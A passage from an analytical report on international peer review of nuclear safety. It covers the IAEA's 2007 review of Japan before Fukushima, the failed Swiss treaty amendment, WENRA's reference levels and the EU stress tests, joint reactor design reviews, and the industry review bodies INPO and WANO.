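The international standard was therefore better than Japanese practice, and the 2007 reviewers did not notice. They had compared NISA's organisation and powers with the IAEA's requirements for regulators, but had not checked Japan's flooding rules against the IAEA's. An IRRS mission can find that inspectors lack the right to enter a plant, but it may not identify what they would overlook during an inspection.

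Nobody can be sure that following the 2007 advice would have prevented the accident. Even a regulator with clear legal powers might have accepted TEPCO's estimate. TEPCO's emergency plans assumed that power would soon return and that only one reactor would be in trouble at a time, which the IAEA acknowledged was in line with typical international practice. A drill at the plant in February 2011 simulated an earthquake that cut off outside power and the failure of an emergency generator, but it assumed that workers would get the generator running again. Binding rules on severe accidents would still have given NISA a reason to ask what would happen if the power did not return.

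### The belief that plants were safe

The IAEA's main explanation in 2015 for the Fukushima Daiichi accident was a "basic assumption" among operators, regulators and the government that Japanese plants were too safe for an accident on this scale. People who held it had little reason to prepare for one. Some also worried that preparing would alarm the public. According to a technical volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, NISA refused to support a drill combining an earthquake with a nuclear accident because it could "worry local residents unnecessarily".

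The report also found that responsibilities were divided among too many bodies and that inspections were too rigid. Some Japanese rules lagged behind international practice, especially on severe accidents and reassessing natural hazards. These findings are convincing, partly because the 2007 team had already recorded several of them.

But the IAEA was reviewing events in which it had played a part, and its account makes its earlier warning sound a little stronger than it was. The 2015 report says the mission had suggested that the law make NISA's independence from the ministry clearer. The suggestion in the 2007 report mentions only the energy agency within the ministry, and treats NISA's independence from that agency as established. Japan ignored some good advice, but the reviewers had told it that it met the international requirement on independence.

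Foreign reviewers should be able to challenge a belief held by a whole industry, because they do not share the local habits. The IMF's evaluators found that its economists had shown the same kind of groupthink before 2008. In Japan, the reviewers recorded the belief and then recommended more work on a related technical subject. They may have held back out of politeness, or because they did not think the belief unusual.

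### The attempt to change the treaty

After the accident, many countries reassessed their plants, including through the "stress tests" in Europe. In June 2011 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that the agency select plants for review at random, so that its reviews would depend less on invitations. Governments did not agree. That September they endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that encouraged countries with nuclear plants to host review missions regularly but kept the missions voluntary.

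Switzerland instead tried to change the Convention, proposing a new paragraph in December 2013. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) includes the full text. The paragraph would have required designers and builders of nuclear plants to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. Its final words were the most controversial: "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants". New reactors can include better protection from the start, but adding it to a thirty-year-old plant may be very expensive or impossible.

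In spring 2014 two-thirds of the parties present and voting agreed to call a conference on the proposal. According to Swissinfo, diplomats told reporters that the United States and Russia, otherwise at odds at the time, were working against it. The United States had the most reactors, and Russia exported more of them than any other country. One European diplomat said that for opponents it was "a matter of national sovereignty" (elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*). Hans Wanner, the head of Switzerland's nuclear regulator, thought that some governments could hardly have got an amended treaty ratified at home, and that many feared the cost of refitting old plants (Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, 2015). Critics replied, according to the same story, that American industry had already spent billions on improvements since Fukushima.

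The Convention allows a two-thirds majority to adopt an amendment, but the parties decided to proceed by consensus, so any one of them could block it. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks and now heads the IAEA, argued that a split would create a "two tiered" system. This was a real danger, because an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and the countries with the oldest reactors might have stayed out.

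On 9 February 2015 the parties dropped the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. It contains three principles:

- Designers and builders of new plants should aim to prevent accidents and to avoid large or early releases of radioactivity.
- Existing plants should have regular safety assessments throughout their lives, followed by timely improvements where these are "reasonably practicable or achievable".
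- National rules should take the IAEA's standards into account.

The declaration is not legally binding, and the parties promised to follow the principles only "as appropriate". An operator that thinks an improvement too expensive can argue that it is not reasonably practicable. But because the declaration was not binding, it applied to all parties at once, without ratification. The parties also promised to cover the principles in their national reports, so other states could at least ask what each country had done. In *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, Wanner's agency, ENSI, called the result a success for nuclear safety and for Switzerland.

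That is a generous view of a failed proposal, but getting a declaration instead of a treaty made less difference than it might seem. Like the declaration, the Swiss text set general objectives and contained no penalty. Its main advantage would have been that campaigners or regulators in countries that ratified it could have pointed to a legal duty to improve old plants.

### Who takes part in 2026

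The latest review meeting took place from 13 to 24 April 2026. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on participation:

| Out of 98 parties | Number |
|---|---|
| Attended the meeting | 87 |
| Attended but did not present their report to their group | 8 |
| Submitted no report | 13 |
| Submitted a report late | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 33 |

The share of parties that attend has hardly changed. In March 2023, 81 of the 91 parties attended, according to *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, an article in an Oxford yearbook. In 2026 the parties acknowledged that incomplete participation limits what the reviews can achieve, a problem the presidents of the two previous meetings had also noted.

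The 13 countries that sent no report have no nuclear power plants, so the review missed little without them. Parties asked each other 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered. The gaps among countries that have plants or are building them are more worrying. China sent its report late. Mexico, which has two reactors, asked no questions. Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, did not answer the questions it received. Iran has a nuclear power plant at Bushehr but is not a party to the convention.

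Attendance also does not measure how rigorous the reviews are. The country groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions, but they also found 22 good practices and 207 "areas of good performance". Judgments still varied between groups, despite new checklists meant to make them consistent. The parties again reaffirmed the Vienna Declaration and said that national reports were in line with its principles. Countries write those reports themselves, so this is weak evidence that old plants have become safer.

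Ukraine told the meeting that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. Russian forces occupy the Zaporizhzhia plant, and the UK government said in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that this prevented Ukraine's regulator from doing its job. Other parties disputed how the plant should appear in the reports. Peer review could not solve Ukraine's problem. The Convention makes each state responsible for the plants on its territory but provides no remedy when another state seizes one.

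### Does voluntary review win candour?

Defenders of the voluntary system argue that officials speak openly about their weaknesses only if they are not penalized for it. The 2007 mission partly supports this argument. Its report records that Japanese companies had planned cover-ups of incidents, that some inspections depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator, and that incidents outside Japan rarely led to improvements. Under a system of grades and lists, officials might have spent the week defending their record. A regulator's legal powers do not guarantee that operators are honest. In 2002 NISA, which had the power to shut plants down, announced the results of an investigation into 29 cases in which TEPCO had falsified inspection records, some dating back to the 1980s.

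Openness helps only if somebody acts on what it reveals, though, and Japan's government faced no pressure to act. It could choose the subjects of the review, leave recommendations unanswered and put off a follow-up. Voluntary review also tends to miss countries that need it, because a government that distrusts foreign experts or knows its regulator is weak is less likely to invite a team. Reviewers may also be too gentle, since they are senior regulators who will have to work with their hosts again and may later host a mission themselves.

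In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which took over duties from several older bodies and is not part of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The new regulator hosted an IRRS mission in January 2016. The review team found that it had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence (IAEA, 2016). *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator*, from World Nuclear News, reported that the team also wanted Japan to change the law to make inspections more effective. The 2007 team had asked for much the same, and Japan had done little about it. This time parliament amended the law in 2017, and a new inspection system started in April 2020.

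The 2007 and 2016 reviews had the same legal force, so stronger IAEA powers cannot explain why Japan responded differently. The Fukushima accident had destroyed the belief that Japanese plants were safe enough, and the new regulator had reason to welcome an outside argument for greater powers. Voluntary review seems to work best for a regulator that already wants to change. It is a poor way to persuade a satisfied government that it has a problem, even though such governments' mistakes are the most likely to surprise their neighbours.

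Reviews could be compulsory even if states remained free to reject the recommendations. States could agree to host a mission at fixed intervals, let the IAEA choose some of the subjects, and explain publicly why they had rejected a recommendation. Officials would still face no fine for admitting a weakness. The 2011 Action Plan moved slightly in this direction by asking for a follow-up within three years of each IRRS mission, but it left governments to arrange one. Japan's follow-up took place in January 2020, four years after its IRRS mission, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020).

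## Aligning nuclear rules in Europe and sharing reactor design reviews

European regulators began comparing their rules years before the Fukushima accident, without having to wait for a government to invite a mission. The heads of the national regulators belong to the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA). Its early work was checking the reactors and regulators of eastern European countries that wanted to join the EU, according to a presentation by GNS (2012), a German nuclear services company. WENRA then examined its own members in the same way. In 2003 it admitted the regulators of seven of those eastern countries, which could then help review the other members.

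### Common reference levels

The 17 regulators wanted to remove any substantial differences in safety between their countries' rules, and between the ways plants applied them. They wrote nearly 300 "reference levels", or requirements for plants and their operators, on 18 subjects from staff training to fire protection. For each subject, one country drafted the levels from IAEA standards and the others debated the draft. Every level contains the word "shall", even where the IAEA only recommends something, so that no country could treat a level as optional.

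Many reference levels set an aim but not a method. One in the 2014 edition reads: "The threats due to combustible gases shall be managed." Some Finnish and Swedish reactors meet it by filling the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, with nitrogen so that hydrogen cannot burn. Most other European plants have devices that remove the hydrogen without electricity.

Each country answered two questions about every level. Did its published rules require it, and did all its plants meet it? An A meant yes, a B meant a difference that the country could justify, and a C meant a gap to close. Panels of regulators from other countries then questioned the evidence. If they were not convinced, the country had to find better evidence or accept a C. Stricter national rules counted as aligned, so nobody had a reason to weaken them. WENRA (2006) published the totals:

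| Grade | National rules | Power plants |
|---|---|---|
| A: meets the level | 55% | 88% |
| B: justified difference | 4% | 6% |
| C: gap to close | 41% | 6% |

The nuclear plants were doing more than the law required, whereas the FATF found countries with good laws and poor results. Operators often did what their regulator wanted without a formal rule, or made improvements on their own initiative. WENRA still counted a missing rule as a gap, because a voluntary arrangement may end when management changes or money runs short.

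Both columns should be read with some caution. The panels became stricter over time and began to look for key words, so a rule could get a C for lacking one. The panels could not check the plants as thoroughly as the rules, and relied mostly on what each regulator knew from its own inspections.

Rules on emergency procedures and severe accidents were among the weakest. Only 20 to 30 per cent of the answers about national rules received an A, compared with about 80 per cent of the answers about plants. In 2006 much of Europe was therefore relying on voluntary preparation for severe accidents, as Japan was. Unlike Japan's regulators, European regulators had recorded this as a gap and promised to close it by 2010.

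### How the gaps closed

Each country published an action plan, and WENRA checked progress every year. Some countries had a lot to change. Czech law was inconsistent with 172 of 288 levels, and Belgian plants fell short on 35. By the end of 2010, the Belgian regulator had closed only 15 of the resulting actions and expected the hardest to take until 2015. WENRA (2011) reported progress everywhere, but several countries had missed the deadline. Regulators could draft new rules, but many needed a government or parliament to approve them. The need for such approval probably also slowed the EU's response to its Basel grade.

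After Fukushima, WENRA revised or added 101 safety reference levels and set 2017 as the new target. WENRA's *Peer Review of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) found that reviewers often reduced the number of levels a country claimed to have put into its rules, though usually not by much.

The 17 countries in WENRA's *Status of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) still had a total of 660 gaps between their national rules and the reference levels, about 11 per cent of the comparisons. By January 2026 the total had fallen to 147, or about 2 per cent, even though the number of levels had grown to 362. Six countries had no gaps and one had 60, according to WENRA's *Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels* (2026). Countries report these figures themselves, and WENRA has not finished checking the latest ones.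 A gap still counts as open if the rule that would close it is only a draft, so some of the remaining gaps may be nearly closed.

This is a better record than the FSB's on crypto-assets or the Basel Committee's on its final capital rules, but it took twenty years. WENRA also had advantages that a global body would lack. Its members are few, and many had helped write the IAEA standards on which they based the levels.

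### The stress tests of 2011–12

Two weeks after the Fukushima accident, EU leaders called for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the Union. WENRA drafted the questions in April 2011. The European Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together the EU's national regulators, agreed the final version in May. Participation was voluntary, but all 14 EU countries with operating reactors took part, as did Switzerland, Ukraine and Lithuania, which was dismantling its plant.

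The review covered three subjects:

- Could the plant withstand an extreme earthquake, flood or storm?
- What would happen if it lost all electrical power, its supply of cooling water, or both?
- How would the staff manage an accident in which fuel melted?

Besides meeting the terms of a plant's licence, operators had to look for "cliff edges", points at which a small increase in a hazard, such as the height of a flood, would suddenly disable much of the safety equipment. Nobody had required TEPCO to do this for Fukushima Daiichi.

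ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012) describes how operators assessed their own plants between June and October 2011. National regulators then checked the results, demanded improvements where necessary and sent in their reports by the end of December. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries read the reports and sent over 2,000 written questions.

In February 2012 the reviewers met in Luxembourg for two weeks. They split into three teams, one for each subject, and every country had to present its report to all three. Each team could compare 17 countries' answers to the same question, which reviewers on a mission to a single country cannot do. In March, groups of eight reviewers spent three or four days in each country and visited a plant of their choice. The host regulator could comment on the draft, but the reviewers had the final say. Nobody reviewed their own country, and Austria, which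 has no nuclear power plants, had a seat on the board in charge.

The tests covered 165 reactors: 132 operating in the EU, 13 that EU countries had shut since the tests began, 15 in Ukraine and 5 in Switzerland. Reviewers had visited 23 sites by October 2012. According to EUbusiness, they saw 54 of the EU's 145 reactors, so they judged most of them from documents alone.

National regulators concluded that no plant had to close for technical reasons, but almost all needed improvements. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) gives the main faults:

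- At four reactors, staff would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling.
- Ten reactors had no instruments on site to measure earthquakes.
- Many plants still lacked protections that countries had agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.
- Some countries did not follow IAEA guidance on earthquakes or floods.
- In several countries, guidelines for severe accidents were out of date or not fully in use.

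Using French figures, the Commission estimated that the improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor and €10 billion to €25 billion in total.

The third fault in the list is the most revealing because it shows that European countries had also failed to act on well-known advice for decades. Such omissions came to light because every country had to answer the same questions at the same time and the national reports were public. In 2007, by contrast, Japan had chosen what the IAEA's reviewers would examine. But the pressure for the European exercise came from a recent disaster, and ENSREG itself warned that the exercise took too many people to repeat often.

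Greenpeace's *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012) called peer review a "structural breakthrough" in a field that governments had kept national, but questioned whether the reviewers were impartial, since some regulators were not independent of the industry. Campaigners also objected that the tests left out plans for protecting people near the plants. In the EU, 111 reactors each had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres.

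Each regulator had to publish an action plan by the end of 2012, and experts from across Europe met in Brussels in April 2013 to review the plans. The Commission wanted most of the improvements in place by 2015. That year Greenpeace complained that several countries had still not carried out crucial ones.

A later check, WENRA (2023), partly supports that complaint. It examined whether plants met ten of the levels on severe accidents. Every participating country met five, and one or two countries fell short on each of the others. Twelve years after Fukushima, Hungary was still adding backup diesel generators, and Bulgaria and Czechia were still building systems to cool molten fuel. The reviewers relied on what countries told them and did not verify it at the plants.

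### Reviews required by European law

In 2014 the EU amended its nuclear safety directive. According to EU Monitor, the amendment strengthened the independence of regulators and set an EU-wide safety objective of preventing accidents and avoiding radioactive releases. The objective resembles the Swiss proposal that failed in Vienna a few months later, but EU members had to write it into national law by August 2017. It was easier to agree within the EU, which already had a procedure for making binding law and did not need the consent of the United States or Russia.

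The directive also requires a peer review of one safety topic every six years, according to *Protection of French nuclear installations against the risk of fire* by ASNR, France's nuclear regulator (known as ASN until 2025). Governments can no longer decline to be reviewed, but each still writes its own plan for dealing with the findings.

The first of these reviews began in 2017 and covered reactor ageing. The second, on fire protection, included 18 EU members, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, according to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*. Reviewers studied national reports, visited selected sites and held two workshops. Outsiders could also submit questions, and the Joint Project (2025), a group of campaigners, hired an independent nuclear expert to do so.

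ENSREG published its summary and 22 country reports in 2025. Some findings are very specific. For example, British operators had to finish a fire safety strategy for the whole Sellafield site and better assess combined hazards at a fuel factory, according to Fire Buyer's *UK Nuclear Sector Earns Praise in Fire Safety Review*. The national action plans were due in 2025 and 2026.

A narrow topic lets reviewers go into this much detail, but at one topic every six years, they would need 108 years to cover the 18 subjects on WENRA's original list.

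### Pooling an objection to the EPR

Approving one new reactor design in several countries is harder than agreeing on what existing plants should achieve. The manufacturer has to satisfy each regulator separately, and each may demand different changes, so one design can become several.

In 2006 a group of regulators set up the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) to reduce this duplication. MDEP's *Phase 1 Summary Report* lists 16 members, including the regulators of the United States, China, Russia and France. The members exchanged their findings on new designs and their experience of building and starting up new plants. Each regulator still applied its own country's rules and made its own licensing decisions.

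The EPR, a large reactor from the French company Areva, shows what such cooperation can achieve. A reactor has a control system for everyday operation and a safety system that must shut it down and cool it if something goes wrong. The two should be independent, so that one fault cannot disable both. While assessing the EPR separately, the British, French and Finnish regulators had all become concerned about its digital controls. Each country's version was slightly different, but the problems were broadly similar.

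On 2 November 2009 the three regulators published the same objection, in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009). World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* (2009) reported that it concerned the "high degree of complex interconnectivity" between the control and safety systems. Because all three raised it, Areva could hardly dismiss the objection as one regulator's preference. MDEP turned the statement into a wider common position in December 2010, and by 2020 the Chinese and Swedish regulators also supported an updated version. The British regulator later wrote to Areva and the French utility EDF that they had "addressed satisfactorily" its concerns, according to NucNet's *UK regulator says EPR design concerns have been addressed*.

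Objections are the easiest thing for regulators to share. Each of the three had already found the problem itself, so none had to rely on another's judgement, and acting together gave them all more influence over the manufacturer. Sharing an approval would have required at least one regulator to accept work it had not done itself.

### Small modular reactors in 2026

That kind of trust matters more for small modular reactors, which companies hope to build largely in factories and sell in many countries. Much of the expected saving comes from making the same product repeatedly, and that saving disappears if every regulator requires a different version.

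The IAEA's Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative has one track for regulators and one for industry. In its first phase, from 2022 to 2024, regulators developed a six-step process for using another regulator's existing assessment. For the second phase, they developed templates and questionnaires to make the process easier to use, according to the IAEA's *Regulatory Cooperation Toolkit*. Rostechnadzor (2025), the Russian regulator, reported that this phase was due to end in late 2026. Each country remains responsible for safety, so the initiative would not produce an international licence even if it fully succeeded.

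Some European regulators have gone further and examined designs together. In 2022 the French, Finnish and Czech regulators began a joint early review of Nuward, a small reactor that an EDF subsidiary is developing. They spent a year on six subjects, including its cooling systems and the plan to put two reactors in one building. The Dutch, Polish and Swedish regulators joined for a second phase. ASNR's *Small modular reactors* (2025) announced the results of that phase in December 2025. France has since launched a third phase, according to World Nuclear News' *International safety assessments of Finnish, French SMRs*.

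Nuclear Engineering International reported that regulators have also finished a joint early review of the LDR-50, a small Finnish reactor that operates at only about 150°C, and found no fundamental safety flaws. Belgium, Italy and Romania are working together on EAGLES-300, a lead-cooled design, with the IAEA's support.

These reviews show designers what different countries will demand, while changes are still cheap. But the first Nuward review took place "outside of any formal licensing process", as EDF put it, and the regulators judged the design against their own national rules. None of them was committed to approving the reactor, so the review cannot show how much work a country would save on a real application.

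### Why countries still want their own approval

One obstacle to mutual recognition of reactor approvals is the question of who pays if a foreign regulator's approval turns out to be wrong. International conventions generally make the plant's operator liable for an accident, and the foreign regulator would normally owe the victims nothing. EU law did not cover victims' compensation when the European Commission reviewed it in 2012. A government that relied on a foreign approval could face the costs of a mistake by officials it could not dismiss.

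Even the EU has left decisions about nuclear safety to its members. After the stress tests, the Commission said that it could not guarantee the safety of any plant, because legal responsibility remained with national authorities. Governments also disagree about whether to use nuclear power at all, and few would want a neighbour's regulator to decide what they may build.

Differences between legal systems are a less obvious problem. The United Kingdom's regulator refers to WENRA's levels as "relevant good practice" in a guide for inspectors, rather than copying them one by one into the country's rules. WENRA's reviewers accepted this as adequate but could not give it an A, B or C. Other countries considered the word "timely" too vague for a regulation. If regulators find it this hard to compare single sentences, they will find it even harder to accept each other's decisions on a whole reactor.

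Countries accept each other's aircraft approvals because airliners have to cross borders. A nuclear power station stays in one country, so a government can insist on its own review and still get its reactor, though the review adds time and expense. Manufacturers of small reactors bear much of that burden, so they want mutual recognition more than most regulators do.

Separate reviews also have some value for safety. In the EPR case, all three regulators found the same problem, but nobody could have known beforehand that they would. If only one regulator had examined the design and had missed the fault, every country that relied on its approval would have bought a faulty reactor.

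## Nuclear operators reviewing each other: INPO and WANO

Governments are reluctant to give up their right to approve reactors, but the companies that run reactors have let other operators inspect their plants for more than forty years. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) organises these reviews in the United States, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does so worldwide. Both are industry bodies and keep their reports on individual plants confidential.

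### Hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had made a similar mistake. Their reactor, which was running at low power, was not damaged, and nobody passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island.

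Soon after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an industry committee proposed an institute to deal with the problems of plant operation, according to the National Academies. Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year without a government order. The Kemeny Commission, President Carter's inquiry into the accident, then suggested that INPO could set standards and evaluate plants independently, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

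*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, gives the best-known explanation of why competitors would agree to this. After Three Mile Island, utility executives realised that the public and politicians would not distinguish between good and bad operators, so one company's accident could close everyone's reactors. Companies in most industries benefit when a rival fails, but a utility could not protect its investment just by running its own plant well, so it had a selfish reason to spend money on improving the worst plant in the country.

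The Price-Anderson Act also gave operators a financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. The blogger Devanney gives this more weight than public opinion, arguing that Three Mile Island made utilities notice that they were each other's insurers. American utilities also had little to lose by cooperating at the time, because most had a local monopoly and were not competing for the same customers.

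An accident at one nuclear plant hurts every operator, but each operator is still tempted to save money and rely on the others to be careful. INPO therefore needed a way to find the operators with weak safety practices and put pressure on them.

### Two weeks with the evaluators

All 22 companies with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belonged to INPO at the beginning of 2025. INPO described its methods that year in a chapter of the NRC's national report. INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and a permanent staff of about 305. Utilities also lend it employees for 18 to 24 months at a time, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. These people take what they have seen at other plants back to their own companies.

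An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews, which also meet WANO's requirements, normally involve 18 to 25 experts. A smaller team visits halfway between full reviews, and its size depends on how well the plant is doing. When INPO evaluated Nine Mile Point in New York State in 2021, 20 evaluators spent two weeks following workers on their jobs, according to Bradshaw (2021), a trade union representative. They then named five strengths and two areas for improvement.

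Reviewers compare what they see with INPO's "performance objectives and criteria", which cover 15 areas such as maintenance, radiation protection and how managers lead. The criteria often go beyond what the law requires. Reviewers also watch the operating crew deal with emergencies in a simulator, where bad habits are easier to notice than in an interview.

The plant gets an overall score from 1 (the best) to 5. The team presents its results to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. It often includes subjective impressions, so that the company can deal with a problem before it affects the plant's performance. A government inspector would find it hard to include such impressions in an official report.

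At its annual conference, INPO also shows the chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. For an executive, being ranked near the bottom in front of their peers is probably worse than being criticized in a written report.

Poor results also raise what members pay for insurance, because INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own collectively. INPO's account does not give the size of the increase. Devanney thinks an American plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, which would make membership voluntary only in theory.

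If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company.

### Peach Bottom

INPO took its criticism of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company, to the company's board. In December 1985 INPO found that the company's performance was still declining. The following month INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors and warned the chairman about the operators' complacency.

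Neither warning was enough, and on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that control room operators had repeatedly been caught sleeping on the job. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, also blamed managers for failing to correct this.

Pate then wrote a much harsher assessment, calling Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and describing a major breakdown in its management. By the end of January 1988 the company was telling the NRC that it had a mandate from its board to act on Pate's recommendations and would do so. On 3 February the company's president, John Austin, resigned, according to Three Mile Island Alert. Nine days later, in its *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988), the company promised changes at every level of management, including the board. The plant restarted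 in 1989.

INPO deserves credit for noticing the decline 15 months before the shutdown, but its first letter went privately to the chairman and did not fix the problem. The second had far more effect, but by then the plant had been idle for ten months and could not reopen without the NRC's permission. The case is therefore weaker evidence than people often suggest that the industry can discipline its own members. INPO's verdict probably still mattered, because a company cannot dismiss other operators, as it can a government inspector, for never having run a plant.

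### Learning from other plants' mistakes

INPO also collects incident reports, because the lesson of Davis-Besse went unheeded. Members must send a first report within six working days for the most urgent events and within about a month for less urgent ones, or submit a final report within 90 days. INPO's staff look for patterns and send warnings to the whole industry. The two most serious kinds of warning contain recommendations that members must act on, and the next review team checks whether they have.

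Serious failures of main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003. A single plant would have seen only its own breakdown, but INPO could see the trend across plants, and in 2004 it began sending specialists to examine generators. It stopped these visits when performance improved, then started monitoring generators again in 2016 after new problems appeared.

The system has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. INPO began special reviews for this type of corrosion in 2003.

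### Taking the model abroad

The Chernobyl accident in 1986 extended the argument about shared fate to operators in different countries. Western utilities did not use that type of reactor and could not influence the Soviet government, but the accident still turned many people against nuclear power. Operators from East and West founded WANO in 1989, with regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. INPO runs the Atlanta centre.

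WANO's reviews work much like INPO's. A team from other companies compares a plant with standards of excellence and writes a confidential report on its strengths and weaknesses. Members also send WANO incident reports, which it analyses and shares. WANO has completed more than 1,000 reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

WANO has less influence over its members than INPO has over its own. INPO's American utilities share a regulator, a liability law and an insurer, and their chief executives meet every year. WANO's members range from private utilities to state companies in rival countries, and no single regulator has the power to close any member's plant if it ignores WANO's advice. A state company whose government is committed to nuclear power also has less reason to fear that an accident abroad will put it out of business.

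Politics also hinders cooperation. INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that several utilities left the Moscow centre for the Paris one because of Russia's war in Ukraine. American export controls have also reduced what INPO can share with WANO.

### What WANO changed after Fukushima

TEPCO belonged to WANO when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. The following month, WANO set up a commission, partly "to close the gaps in WANO performance" (Energy Industry Report, 2012). In October 2011, members meeting in Shenzhen unanimously approved the commission's recommendations, which were meant to make WANO "more effective, credible, efficient and visible" (World Nuclear News, *Moves to strengthen WANO*). Their aims included improving the quality and consistency of WANO's work worldwide (WANO, 2015).

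The biggest change was that reviewers, who had concentrated on preventing accidents, now also examine how well a plant could limit the damage from one. *Safety seven years on*, by Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, calls this one of the lessons of Fukushima. WANO also made plans to help members in an emergency.

Reviews went from every six years to every four, with a follow-up visit halfway. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centres had to hire more staff to manage this. Every member also had to accept a review of its head office by 2018. Kearney (2011) reported in *WANO expands scope of activities* that members that did not comply would face sanctions.

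WANO still does not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it, as the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) explains. Its reviewers check whether the operator is properly managing the features the design needs for safety. A team could therefore notice that nobody was maintaining a sea wall, but would not normally judge whether the wall was high enough. At Fukushima Daiichi, the crucial question was how high a flood the plant could withstand.

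More recently, WANO has started collecting about 60 indicators every quarter from over 400 reactors. Some are early signs of trouble, such as a growing maintenance backlog. INPO began continuous monitoring of American plants in 2014.

### Are the plants safer?

American plants have improved greatly. In 1980 the country's reactors produced less than 60 per cent of the electricity they could have generated at full power. Today, according to INPO, the median plant is available to produce more than 93 per cent, though this is a slightly different measure. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates are near their lowest ever. Unplanned shutdowns are far less common than they were, although scrams (sudden reactor shutdowns) increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record low years. INPO traced the equipment failures behind the increase mainly to four systems, including the feedwater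 pumps and pipes and the main transformers.

Fewer scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) are a good sign, because each one relies on the safety equipment working. But scrams are only an indirect measure of the risk of a meltdown, since meltdowns are too rare to count. The Davis-Besse plant, for example, was able to run smoothly with a hole in its reactor lid.

It is also hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to INPO. Every American operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO to compare with. The NRC changed its rules at the same time, after Three Mile Island, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* stresses the part those reforms played. Some of the weaker plants closed, which raised the average. Owners also had a financial reason to improve. Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*,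 that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million.

Camacho also mentions a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. That result depends on the model's assumptions about what would have happened without INPO. Place himself gives most of the credit to the utilities. INPO very likely helped, because it spread good practice to plants that would not otherwise have seen it, but nobody has measured how much.

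### The price of secrecy

INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly because they know the information will stay private. Members may not pass its reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and should keep them out of lawsuits. The argument is plausible, since an engineer who would tell a visiting colleague that a pump worries him might keep quiet if a lawyer could quote him in court.

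Private ratings can also be more demanding than public ones. The NRC publishes its ratings of reactors, and put 90 out of 95 in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Place said in January 2026 that just under 70 per cent of the plants INPO works with, including some abroad, were in its category for plants that need the least attention. The two figures are not directly comparable because INPO has higher standards. But INPO evidently sees differences between plants that the public ratings don't show, and people who live near the weaker plants cannot find out which ones they are.

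Outsiders cannot check INPO's claims about the industry as a whole either. By 2030, INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors to more serious ones. In its chapter of the national report, dated January 2025, it wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place said the industry had beaten its target every year. Both statements may be true, but the public cannot check them without the figures.

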